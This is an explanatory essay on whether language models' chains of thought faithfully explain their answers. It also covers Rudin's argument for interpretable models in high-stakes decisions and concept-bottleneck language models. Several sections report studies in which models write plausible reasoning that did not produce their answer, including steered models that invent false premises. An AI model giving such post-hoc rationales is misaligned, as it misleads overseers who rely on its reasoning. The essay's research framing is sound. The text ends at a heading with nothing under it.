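# Explaining language models after the fact or making their reasoning interpretable: can a chain of thought guide behaviour?

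## How a language model reaches an answer, and what would count as explaining it

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. It often does better on a hard question if it first writes out intermediate steps. Researchers call everything the model writes between receiving the question and giving its answer a chain of thought. They disagree about whether this text explains the answer, although it resembles an explanation in that it is in ordinary language, comes before the answer and usually leads up to it. The disagreement grew out of an older argument about machine learning in courts, hospitals and banks. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on models whose reasoning people can follow, not on opaque models that someone explains afterwards. A model that writes a chain of thought doesn't fit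 neatly into either category because of how it produces text.

### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are mostly fragments of words. A common word such as "is" often has its own token, while other words are built from pieces such as "pre" and "ing". *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes precisely how the network processes them. The network takes a sequence of tokens, runs once from its first layer to its last (a forward pass), and produces a probability for every token that might come next. A component called attention lets the computation at each position draw on the positions before it. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again.

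Each pass can do only a limited amount of work, because the network has a fixed number of layers. A problem that needs more work has to be spread over several passes, with intermediate results carried from one pass to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that only the tokens carry these results. Real systems also store some internal results to save time, but these add no information, because the network could recompute them all from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board before each loss. That person would write down useful results, but might also do several calculations in their head for each word, or use abbreviations that a visitor couldn't understand.

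But the context also contains the question, and whatever the network works out from the question in an early pass remains available in every later one. So even if only tokens carry information between passes, the answer need not come from the reasoning tokens alone.

### What the order of writing implies

Let x be the question, t the reasoning text and y the answer. The probability that a model produces a particular text and a particular answer is then, in the notation that Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *CRAFT*, use:

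p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

The model draws a text given the question, then draws an answer given the question and the text together.

This follows from the chain rule of probability, and so does p(y | x) p(t | x, y), which puts the answer first. The version above is informative because it matches the order in which the model samples. The model generates the text before the answer and then computes the answer from an input that includes the text, so the text *can* influence the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot.

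The last factor, p(y | x, t), is conditioned on the question x as well as the reasoning t, and the network need not use t. At one extreme, p(y | x, t) equals p(y | x) for every t, so replacing the reasoning would not change the probability of any answer. At the other extreme, p(y | x, t) equals p(y | t), so the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. A real model can fall anywhere between these extremes, and its position can vary from question to question.

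### Three routes to the same text

People hope that the question shapes the text and the text shapes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) contrasts this with a shortcut in which the question influences the answer without going through the text. A third possibility is an early decision, in which the network's state already favours one answer when the question ends and this shapes both the text and the answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in this condition as explaining rather than reasoning. The formula has no separate term for an early decision, since the network computes it from x. But it matters to a reader, because a text and an answer with a common origin will tend to agree even when neither depends on the other.

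A multiple-choice question in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) asks several small models whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is (A) implausible or (B) plausible. Suppose a model writes that Mbappé is a footballer, that going in studs up is a way of tackling in football, and that the sentence is therefore plausible, and then answers B.

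If the answer came through the text, the network did not firmly favour either answer until the model had written "footballer". Replacing that word with "tennis player" should then change the answer to A. If the answer came by the shortcut, the pairing of that name with that phrase in the question was enough to produce B when the model answered. The answer would still be B after the replacement, because the original text, though true, did not affect it. If the decision came early, the network's state favoured "plausible" before the first word of reasoning, and the model then wrote premises to support it. If the state had favoured "implausible", the model might have written an equally fluent argument for A.

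Cox and colleagues produced that last situation deliberately. They found a pattern in the models' internal state, present before any reasoning, that predicted the final answer well on most of their tasks. When they pushed the state towards the opposite answer while the model was writing, the answer often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes changed to match. In one case, the reasoning for the new answer included the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Prediction alone would have been weaker evidence that the early state influences the answer, because on an easy question the written steps might independently lead to the same answer.

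To find out which route produced the Mbappé text, one has to change one part of the process and watch what follows, because reading the text more carefully will not reveal it. Bao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On additions of long numbers, replacing digits in the written working barely changed accuracy (78.2% to 76.4%), while adding a wrong suggestion to the instruction and leaving the working intact cut it to 22.8%. On school-level word problems, corrupting the working cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the wrong suggestion did no harm. The figures are no guide to current models, but they show that the route depends on the task as well as the model, so whether a model uses its reasoning may have no single answer.

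The way a model reaches its answer can also change partway through a text. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine models' internal states settle on an answer with when their text reaches it. The two points often differ, most commonly because the model keeps writing reasoning after the answer has settled. The opening of such a text may have helped produce the answer even though the rest did not.

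### Reasoning on request and reasoning by training

Users produced the earliest chains of thought by adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt, or by giving the model a few worked examples to imitate, so that it wrote out steps instead of answering at once. Reasoning models write at length because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not reward the model for making its reasoning clear to a human reader. Levy and colleagues point out that the reasoning is then under no particular constraint, as long as it helps to produce that answer.

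How a model is trained may affect whether its answer depends on the reasoning it writes. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers came closer to this pattern than ordinary models or models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Many reasoning models also write two texts, a long stretch of thinking and then a tidier set of steps in the response itself. Fu and colleagues treat these as separate variables because the answer could depend on either.

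The thinking is still ordinary generated text. The programmer Armin Ronacher notes that special marker tokens separate it from the response and that software then routes it elsewhere. It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models*. When Anthropic introduced its "extended thinking" mode, it described the mode as the same model taking more time, and it showed users the raw text. According to Anthropic's current documentation page, *Thinking*, no setting now returns the raw chain of thought. Users get a summary that a different model writes or, by default on the newest models, no text. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers summaries.

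The summary played no part in producing the answer, so it is not the t in the formula. Even if the answer depended entirely on the hidden reasoning, the user sees only a description of that reasoning. Researchers who study the reasoning itself need a model that exposes it, or access from inside the company.

### Explaining afterwards, and building a model people can read

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) sorts explanation methods by whether they need a special kind of model. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model, for example by highlighting the words that most affected a classification or by generating a sentence of justification. They work on almost any model and cannot make it perform worse, but critics object that their explanations may be false. Intrinsic methods rely on a model that its designers have constrained to be readable. One example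 in the survey is a network that must turn a question about a passage into a small program (find the relevant items, filter them, take the largest number) and run it to get the answer. How the network arrives at the program may still be obscure.

Like that program, a chain of thought comes between the question and the answer, but the model doesn't have to get its answer by carrying out the steps the text describes. If an early decision fixed the answer, the reasoning is post-hoc even though it appears before the answer. Cox and colleagues use the word this way, so "post-hoc" can refer either to when a text appears or to when the answer was settled.

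Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other. Their example is attention. Many researchers had taken attention weights as a built-in display of what a network was using, until later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

### Faithful and plausible

The same paper draws a distinction that most of the later debate relies on. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who assumes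 the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not rate an explanation's faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human raters measure plausibility instead. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting misrepresented what the model had used.

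Language models are unusually good at producing plausible explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example similar to the Mbappé question, in which a model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in was plausible. With the options in one order, the model said the sentence was plausible because throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it said the sentence was implausible because goalkeepers or defenders usually take throw-ins. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have little reason to suspect that the order of the options affected the answer.

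Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input where it doesn't match the model. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, given a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Three requirements

Whether a text "accurately represents the reasoning process" is still hard to test directly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which warns against taking chains of thought as explanations on trust, breaks this criterion into requirements that can be examined separately. A text has *causal relevance* if the answer depends on it. If replacing a written step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that step was irrelevant. A text has *completeness* if it discloses everything that made a relevant difference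 to the answer, and *soundness* if its steps are valid and lead to the answer given. The paper does not require the text to match the internal computation piece by piece.

Their running example asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. Adapting it shows how each requirement can fail while the others hold.

- **Causal relevance.** The model writes that this is the familiar 5-12-13 triangle, whose perimeter is 30, and answers 30. That is correct, and recognising the triangle really was what produced the answer. But the recognition worked directly from the question. Change the written 30 to 31 and the model still answers 30.
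- **Completeness.** The prompt mentions that a teacher got 30. Without that remark the model would have added the two legs and answered 17. With it, the model writes a full and correct derivation, and its answer does depend on the steps. The text never mentions the teacher.
- **Soundness.** The model writes that the third side is 5 + 12 = 17, so the perimeter is 34, and answers 34. The answer came from these steps and from nothing else. The steps are wrong.

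The text that ends in 34 is perfectly faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, since it reports bad reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues would not call it faithful, because they reserve the word for texts that meet all the requirements. It seems cleaner to treat soundness separately from faithfulness, since an auditor looking for a model's mistakes would want the text that ends in 34.

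Actual failures often combine unsound steps with missing ones. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the third side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. The written steps are unsound, and they leave out whatever made the correction.

Jia and colleagues express a similar set of conditions in terms of information theory. They call a text t complete when I(x; y | t) is close to zero, meaning that once one knows the text, the question x tells one almost nothing more about the answer y. This can be measured without designing a special trap for each task, but it is not quite the same requirement, because a text can meet it without disclosing where its information came from. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copies it into its working without citing the prompt. The text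 then predicts the answer 32 perfectly, so the measure detects no shortcut, but a reader would not learn from the text that the error came from the prompt.

The requirements also call for different kinds of evidence. A competent reader can check soundness by reading the reasoning. Causal relevance never shows in a transcript, as Jia and colleagues stress of their own version of it, so testing it requires altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Testing completeness requires altering the question, finding something that changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

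## Rudin's case for constrained models, and the defence of explaining afterwards

Checking an explanation matters most when somebody has to act on it, as a judge or a loan officer does. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) discusses models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, whether a borrower will default, or whether the air is safe to breathe. Such models typically output only a score. To find out why a score was high, analysts often fitted a second, simpler model to the first one's predictions and read that. Rudin wanted them instead to build the first model in a form that people could read.

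Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Someone studying a complicated but published network knows which variables go in and can examine its parts, whereas outsiders may be unable even to run a secret formula, however simple it is. Rudin gives no general definition of interpretability, because the restrictions that make a model interpretable depend on the subject. Designers might require a risk score never to fall as the number of past offences rises, or keep a list of rules short enough to remember. A restriction that helps with a table of test results may make no sense for photographs.

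### Why a second model can mislead

Rudin's first argument concerns fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanatory model's output matches the black box's. If the two always matched, the explanatory model would compute the same thing and nobody would need the black box. If they match for only 90% of defendants, say, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

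That conclusion is stronger than the 90% figure supports. A black box can be accurate even if its explanation is poor, and a judge who sees both outputs can spot the cases where they differ, but not those where the two models agree for different reasons. Rudin regards this as the more important problem.

Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In all of Rudin's data sets, however, race correlates with both. A second model could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because the defendant is black, but that rule would give the wrong grounds for them.

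Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores and found that black defendants were more likely to receive high scores, even after it controlled for age, sex and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS was biased. The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016) replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the statistics were faulty. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, addressed to the firm behind COMPAS, ProPublica defended the regression as a search for a link between race and high scores that the other factors could not explain.

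Even that aim requires the right adjustment for age. Under the published formula for COMPAS, each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested this on data from Broward County, Florida. They reasoned that people with no criminal record before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the bottom edge of a plot of scores against age should show what age alone contributes. The published formula would make that edge a straight line, but the edge fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

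A regression that fits a straight line to such a curve gets the effect of age wrong, and part of the error can show up as an effect of race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin, Wang and Coker found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They could not rule out that it did, because only the firm could check their reconstruction. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) reports that the firm later called the published formula an informal description, and Rudin, Wang and Coker took the firm's reply as a sign that the real formula does transform age.

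### COMPAS against three rules

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS fits in a few lines. A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced it from the Broward County data:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
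- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) compared lists of this kind with COMPAS, whose model is secret, on the records of 6,907 people. Neither was very accurate. The lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a gap much smaller than the variation between test samples, so COMPAS showed no advantage over the lists.

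Both methods also wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. With the rule list, a reader can work out why. It has no rule about race, and none of the best lists used race even when the researchers gave it to the program as a variable. But the rules count youth and past crimes, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6). People can at least see the rules when they argue about whether a court should accept that result.

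Rudin also argues that the length of the COMPAS questionnaire makes errors likely. It has more than 130 items, and staff enter the answers by hand. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error. For a rule list that needs only age, sex and number of priors, the chance is about 3%.

The figure of 130 overstates the problem, though. According to the *Official Response to Science Advances* by equivant (the firm's newer name), most of the items assess a defendant's needs and the risk score has only six inputs. Some inputs combine several answers, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. The chance of at least one mistake in 26 entries is about 23%, still nearly eight times the chance for the short list, but many mistakes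 would be too small to change a decision.

Readers can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it. Anyone who reads the three rules can see that they don't include the charge. Rudin and colleagues value this list because people can see what it computes and criticise it, but they don't recommend that courts adopt it.

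### Putting a price on length

CORELS looks for the model f, within a family of permitted models F, that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[f misclassifies case i] + λ × size(f)

The first term is the share of the n training cases that the model gets wrong. The size is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule, in units of error. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. In a data set of 7,000 people, the rule must correct at least 70 more classifications than it makes wrong.

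Suppose a three-rule list misclassifies 34% of cases and a ten-rule list misclassifies 30%. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, their totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the program selects the shorter list even though it makes more mistakes. The formula can thus trade accuracy for simplicity, and Rudin claims that the loss of accuracy is small on many real problems. For the Broward County lists, Angelino and colleagues set the penalty, λ, at 0.005 per rule, half the value in this example.

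Finding the best list is hard because there are so many possible lists. CORELS builds them rule by rule, and for each unfinished list it calculates the lowest total that any completion could reach. If that is higher than the lowest total found so far for a complete list, it discards the unfinished list and every list that extends it. When the search ends, the program has proved that no list in the family has a lower total than the one it returns. Older methods for building decision trees choose one split at a time and don't guarantee that the result is the best tree. When one of their trees predicts badly, nobody can tell whether simple trees can't do better or the method missed a better one.

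### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, though many researchers assume that the most accurate models must be opaque. Her claim applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or number of missed payments. She grants that deep networks have large advantages on pixels and sound waves. Even so, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images came close to the accuracy of the ordinary networks it was built from.

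Some of the evidence comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but such comparisons don't measure one benefit of readable models. These models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

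A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO provides a cleaner comparison. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, because they did not expect a readable model to do as well. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted several kinds of model to the data. The last three columns of the table show how much each model relies on a variable. A value of 1.18 means that scrambling the variable raises the model's loss, a measure of error, by 18%, and 1.00 means that scrambling it makes no difference.

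| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies are within about two percentage points of one another, roughly the uncertainty in each. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%, and a decision tree with seven endpoints scored about 72%. The reliance figures also support Rudin's point about race. Logistic regression relies heavily on debt burden and the additive model ignores it, yet they predict about equally well. Anyone who used one of these models to explain another could easily name the wrong variable.

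Later results qualify Rudin's case without refuting it. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the existence of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as contentious. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate model was a black box, with an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per variable. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) A predictor built from the black box's explanations was nearly as accurate as the black box itself, which the paper takes as support for keeping the black box and explaining it.

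The loss comes from correlation between variables, and the study puts it at 1–2% of R², the share of variation explained, at the correlations typical of tabular data. But correlation also allows an explanation to predict well while naming the wrong cause, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't settle Rudin's objection. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those that optimise for short models take much longer to train. Rudin had already accepted this drawback, arguing that a flawed model in a high-stakes decision is worse than extra computing time.

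### Why there should be a simple model to find

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four accounts of one murder. The models that come close to the best accuracy form the Rashomon set.

Suppose every complicated model has a simpler one whose function is within a small distance δ of its own. Shallow decision trees, for instance, can often approximate deeper ones. If we fill the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius δ, the centre of each ball is an accurate model. The simpler model near it lies inside the same ball, so it is accurate too. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of balls that fit inside it.

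Random variation in the outcomes tends to make the set large. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, so no model can predict perfectly. This noise also makes complicated models prone to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts who notice this move to a simpler family of models, where a larger share perform about as well as the best one.

This makes accurate simple models likely, though not necessarily easy to find, where outcomes are noisy and simple functions can approximate complicated ones. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says explicitly that the reasoning doesn't extend to "non-noisy" problems, where the right label involves no chance. For example, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin counts computer vision and language among these problems and says that extremely complex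 networks dominate both.

### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin doubts that the market will move to readable models without pressure. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula but not for three rules that anyone can copy, and it isn't harmed when a mistyped entry keeps someone in prison. Rudin also expects little from a legal right to an explanation, like the one associated with European data protection law, because it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate or complete.

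The stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Public bodies or foundations could pay a lump sum to develop these models and release them. The weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin acknowledges that too broad a ban could drive companies out of useful work.

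The ban depends on the evidence about accuracy, since it does not apply where the black box predicts better. The reporting rule would be useful either way. If the black box really scored 0.917 and the interpretable model 0.900, a hospital or court could decide whether the difference was worth giving up a model its staff could read.

### What an imperfect explanation is good for

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that explanations of black boxes are approximations but denies that this makes them useless. Rudin compares the explanation with the model, but scientists often use a model to learn about the world. An explanation can suggest a hypothesis that they then test by other methods. Oh calls this "mediated understanding" and adds a principle of "bounded factivity", which allows an explanation to simplify provided its users say where it departs from the truth and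 check what follows from it.

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes in images of human pancreas tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network focused on other cell types and on nerve structures, and the explanations highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. The team then measured the distance between fat cells and islets directly. The fat cells were closer in patients with diabetes, and key associations remained significant after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index. Those measurements would still be valid even if the explanations had misdescribed the network.

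This is a good answer to the claim that only interpretable models can teach people anything. It is less help to a defendant who wants to know what the score was based on, because no laboratory measurement can answer that. Oh's defence covers only accessible models used for scientific discovery. It explicitly excludes proprietary systems and generative models, which include language models.

Oh also argues that interpretable models are in no better position, because they too are simplifications. On this view, people who accept a readable model that only roughly fits the world should also accept an explanation that only roughly fits a model. A rule list can mispredict what defendants go on to do, and researchers can measure that error by counting wrong predictions. But explaining a black box adds a second possible error, a mismatch between the explanation and the model, which is much harder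 to measure. Oh acknowledges this difficulty, citing a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods for scoring the importance of variables can do no better than guessing at how a network behaves. Methods designed for a particular question can do better.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) also offer a practical defence in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. Many companies lack the expertise to build specialised interpretable models, so they must choose between a basic decision tree, which may not be competitive, and a ready-made neural network. Madsen and colleagues noted in their earlier survey that post-hoc methods also have a role in legal proceedings that Rudin's alternative cannot fill, because when a model has already harmed someone, a court needs an account of that model and it is too late to have built a different one.

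### Transparent models that people cannot follow

People may be able to inspect every part of a model and still not understand it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, give the example of a decision tree that has grown too large for anyone to take in. Small trees can mislead too. They cite an experiment in which people tended to pick the variable at the top of a tree as the most important, which it need not be. A short linear formula doesn't help either if its variables are uninterpretable numbers produced by another network. Interpretability therefore depends partly on who is reading the model.

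One remedy is to extract a short explanation from a large model. Rudin describes a lending model made up of hundreds of alternative grounds for refusal, such as having at least four bad past trades. The bank needs to show an applicant only one ground that applies, because any one is sufficient for refusal. Software could produce this explanation after the decision, and it would still be true to the model because it is part of the model. Sokol and Vogt conclude that the timing of an explanation matters less than whether it comes from the model itself or from a separate model built to imitate it.

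Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. This warning applies to some of Rudin's own examples more than others. One test of faithfulness they describe is to delete the parts of the input that are important according to an explanation and check whether the prediction changes. A three-rule list passes easily, since a person can carry out the rules by hand and get every prediction the model would make.

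The bird classifier is a harder case. Its final decision is a weighted sum of similarities, but a deep network determines what counts as similar, and a person who sees two matching patches of feathers doesn't know what the network matched. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues find the same weakness in networks that answer a question by running a readable program. A step may be labelled "filter" while the small network that performs it does something else. A model's readable form therefore guarantees less when more of its computation happens inside such components.

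### From rule lists to written reasoning

Calling a language model's written steps its "reasoning" raises the same problem with names, since the network may not have performed the steps the text describes. By Rudin's argument, the stated grounds must be the ones that produced the answer. It isn't enough that they lead to it, because the rule about race also led to the right predictions. If the stated grounds produced the answer only most of the time, readers need a way to recognise the exceptions, particularly when the reasoning looks good.

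Rudin's argument about fidelity applies less well to chains of thought. A perfect explanation of COMPAS could replace COMPAS because it would cover every defendant, but a chain of thought covers only one question. Even if it were perfectly faithful, so that the answer depended only on its text, people would still need the model to write the text for the next question. Editing a chain of thought may also change the model's answer, whereas editing a second model fitted to COMPAS scores could not change the scores COMPAS gives.

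Rudin's remedy, using interpretable models instead of black boxes, is the part of her case that applies least to language models. Defendants' records are noisy tables, and a short list of rules matched the accuracy of the proprietary score. The argument from noise gives no reason to expect an equally accurate interpretable model for language, although some developers are trying to build interpretable language models. A ban on black boxes that applies only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists would not affect most uses of language models.

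It would still apply to some. If a court asked a language model to predict rearrest from a defendant's age, sex and number of prior offences, it could use the three rules instead. Even if the model wrote a page of sensible reasoning about the defendant, the court would still have to say what it gained by using the model rather than the rules.

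## Language models built to be interpretable

People who accept Rudin's case against explaining opaque models afterwards can still apply it to language models, even though nobody has a short list of rules that writes English. They keep the large network but constrain part of it, so that the computation behind each word includes something a person can read. Julius Adebayo, chief executive of the company Guide Labs, argues for this approach in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). Adebayo thinks developers should build models to be understandable from the start, because reverse engineering finished models has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer and understand.

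### A layer of named concepts

The best-known constraint of this kind is the concept bottleneck, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) applied to grading arthritis and identifying birds. To grade arthritis, the network first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as "bone spurs present", and then predicts the grade from those concepts alone. A doctor who sees a bone spur that the network missed can correct that prediction and get a new grade.

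A function φ turns the input x into concept activations c, and a second function ψ turns c into the output y. Each training example is labelled with the right concepts as well as the right answer. The concept loss penalises activations that differ from the concept labels, and the prediction loss penalises wrong answers. Developers can train the two functions separately, with ψ learning from the true concepts, or together on both losses, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes.

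If ψ is linear, the score for each possible output is a sum with one term per concept. Suppose a tiny language model has three concepts and must continue "The patient was given a new" with either "drug" or "car".

| Concept | Activation | Weight for "drug" | Contribution | Weight for "car" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Shopping | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
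| Formal tone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total score | | | 3.0 | | −0.4 |

The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives "drug" a 97% chance. If we set "medicine" to zero, the scores become 0.3 and 0.5, and the chance of "drug" falls to 45%. We can calculate this from the table without running the model again, because each concept adds the same amount regardless of the other concepts' values. If a formal tone favoured "drug" only in medical texts, its contribution would depend on the medicine entry, and no single number could describe it.

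As with the bird classifier, though, the sum explains only the last step. It doesn't show why the network set "medicine" to 0.9 or whether that number has anything to do with medicine.

### Labelling the training text

Guide Labs applied this idea to *Steerling-8B*, a language model with 8 billion parameters that it released in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe the model in full in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

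A concept loss needs labelled text, and the team found no existing list of concepts broad enough for web pages, code and mathematics. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had another language model attach 10 to 15 tags to each. They then grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would be in the same cluster. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the others and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Most are subjects, and about 80 are tones of voice. A smaller model trained on these examples then labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

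A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which word. During training, the team therefore combined the activations k_t at the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The concept loss compares this value with the label, so the model can satisfy the loss by detecting the concept at any one token.

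### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model that learns to restore masked tokens instead of predicting the next token. It generates text one block at a time, starting with 64 masks and filling them in order of confidence.

The concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output layer. It takes the transformer's internal state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, and splits it into three parts:

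h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, the score for any word is also a sum of three parts, and the first two can be split into contributions from single concepts. Late in training, the team limited the module to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token.

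Further losses train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss and discourage overlap between the two sets. For much of the training, the team also replaced some of the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. This was meant to stop the named activations from picking up information unrelated to their names.

A user can ask three things about a passage that the model wrote:

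- **Which concepts raised the scores of these words?** The software adds up each concept's contributions over the passage and ranks them.
- **Which words of the prompt mattered?** The software measures how the score changes as each prompt token's representation moves from the mask to its actual value. Training has made the mask a familiar sign that information is missing, whereas a blank input would be strange to an ordinary model.
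- **Which training texts resemble it?** The software searches the labelled chunks for similar passages. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues stress that this finds similarity and does not show that a text caused the output.

Users can also steer the model by taking the vector it already uses for a concept and adding it to the model's internal state at several layers, or subtracting it. The team tested this late in pre-training, with a judge model scoring the results from 0 to 2. Steering brought out the chosen concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality of the text was much lower (0.97 against 1.59), and about a third of the concepts didn't activate at any strength.

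The team thought steering had scored lower than prompting because the model had not seen such additions in training, so they trained it to respond to them. This raised steering's combined score for concept and quality from 1.02 to 1.15, close to the 1.16 that prompting scored on the earlier version. Making a concept part of the model's computation was therefore not enough to make it a good way to control the model.

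### What the constraint costs

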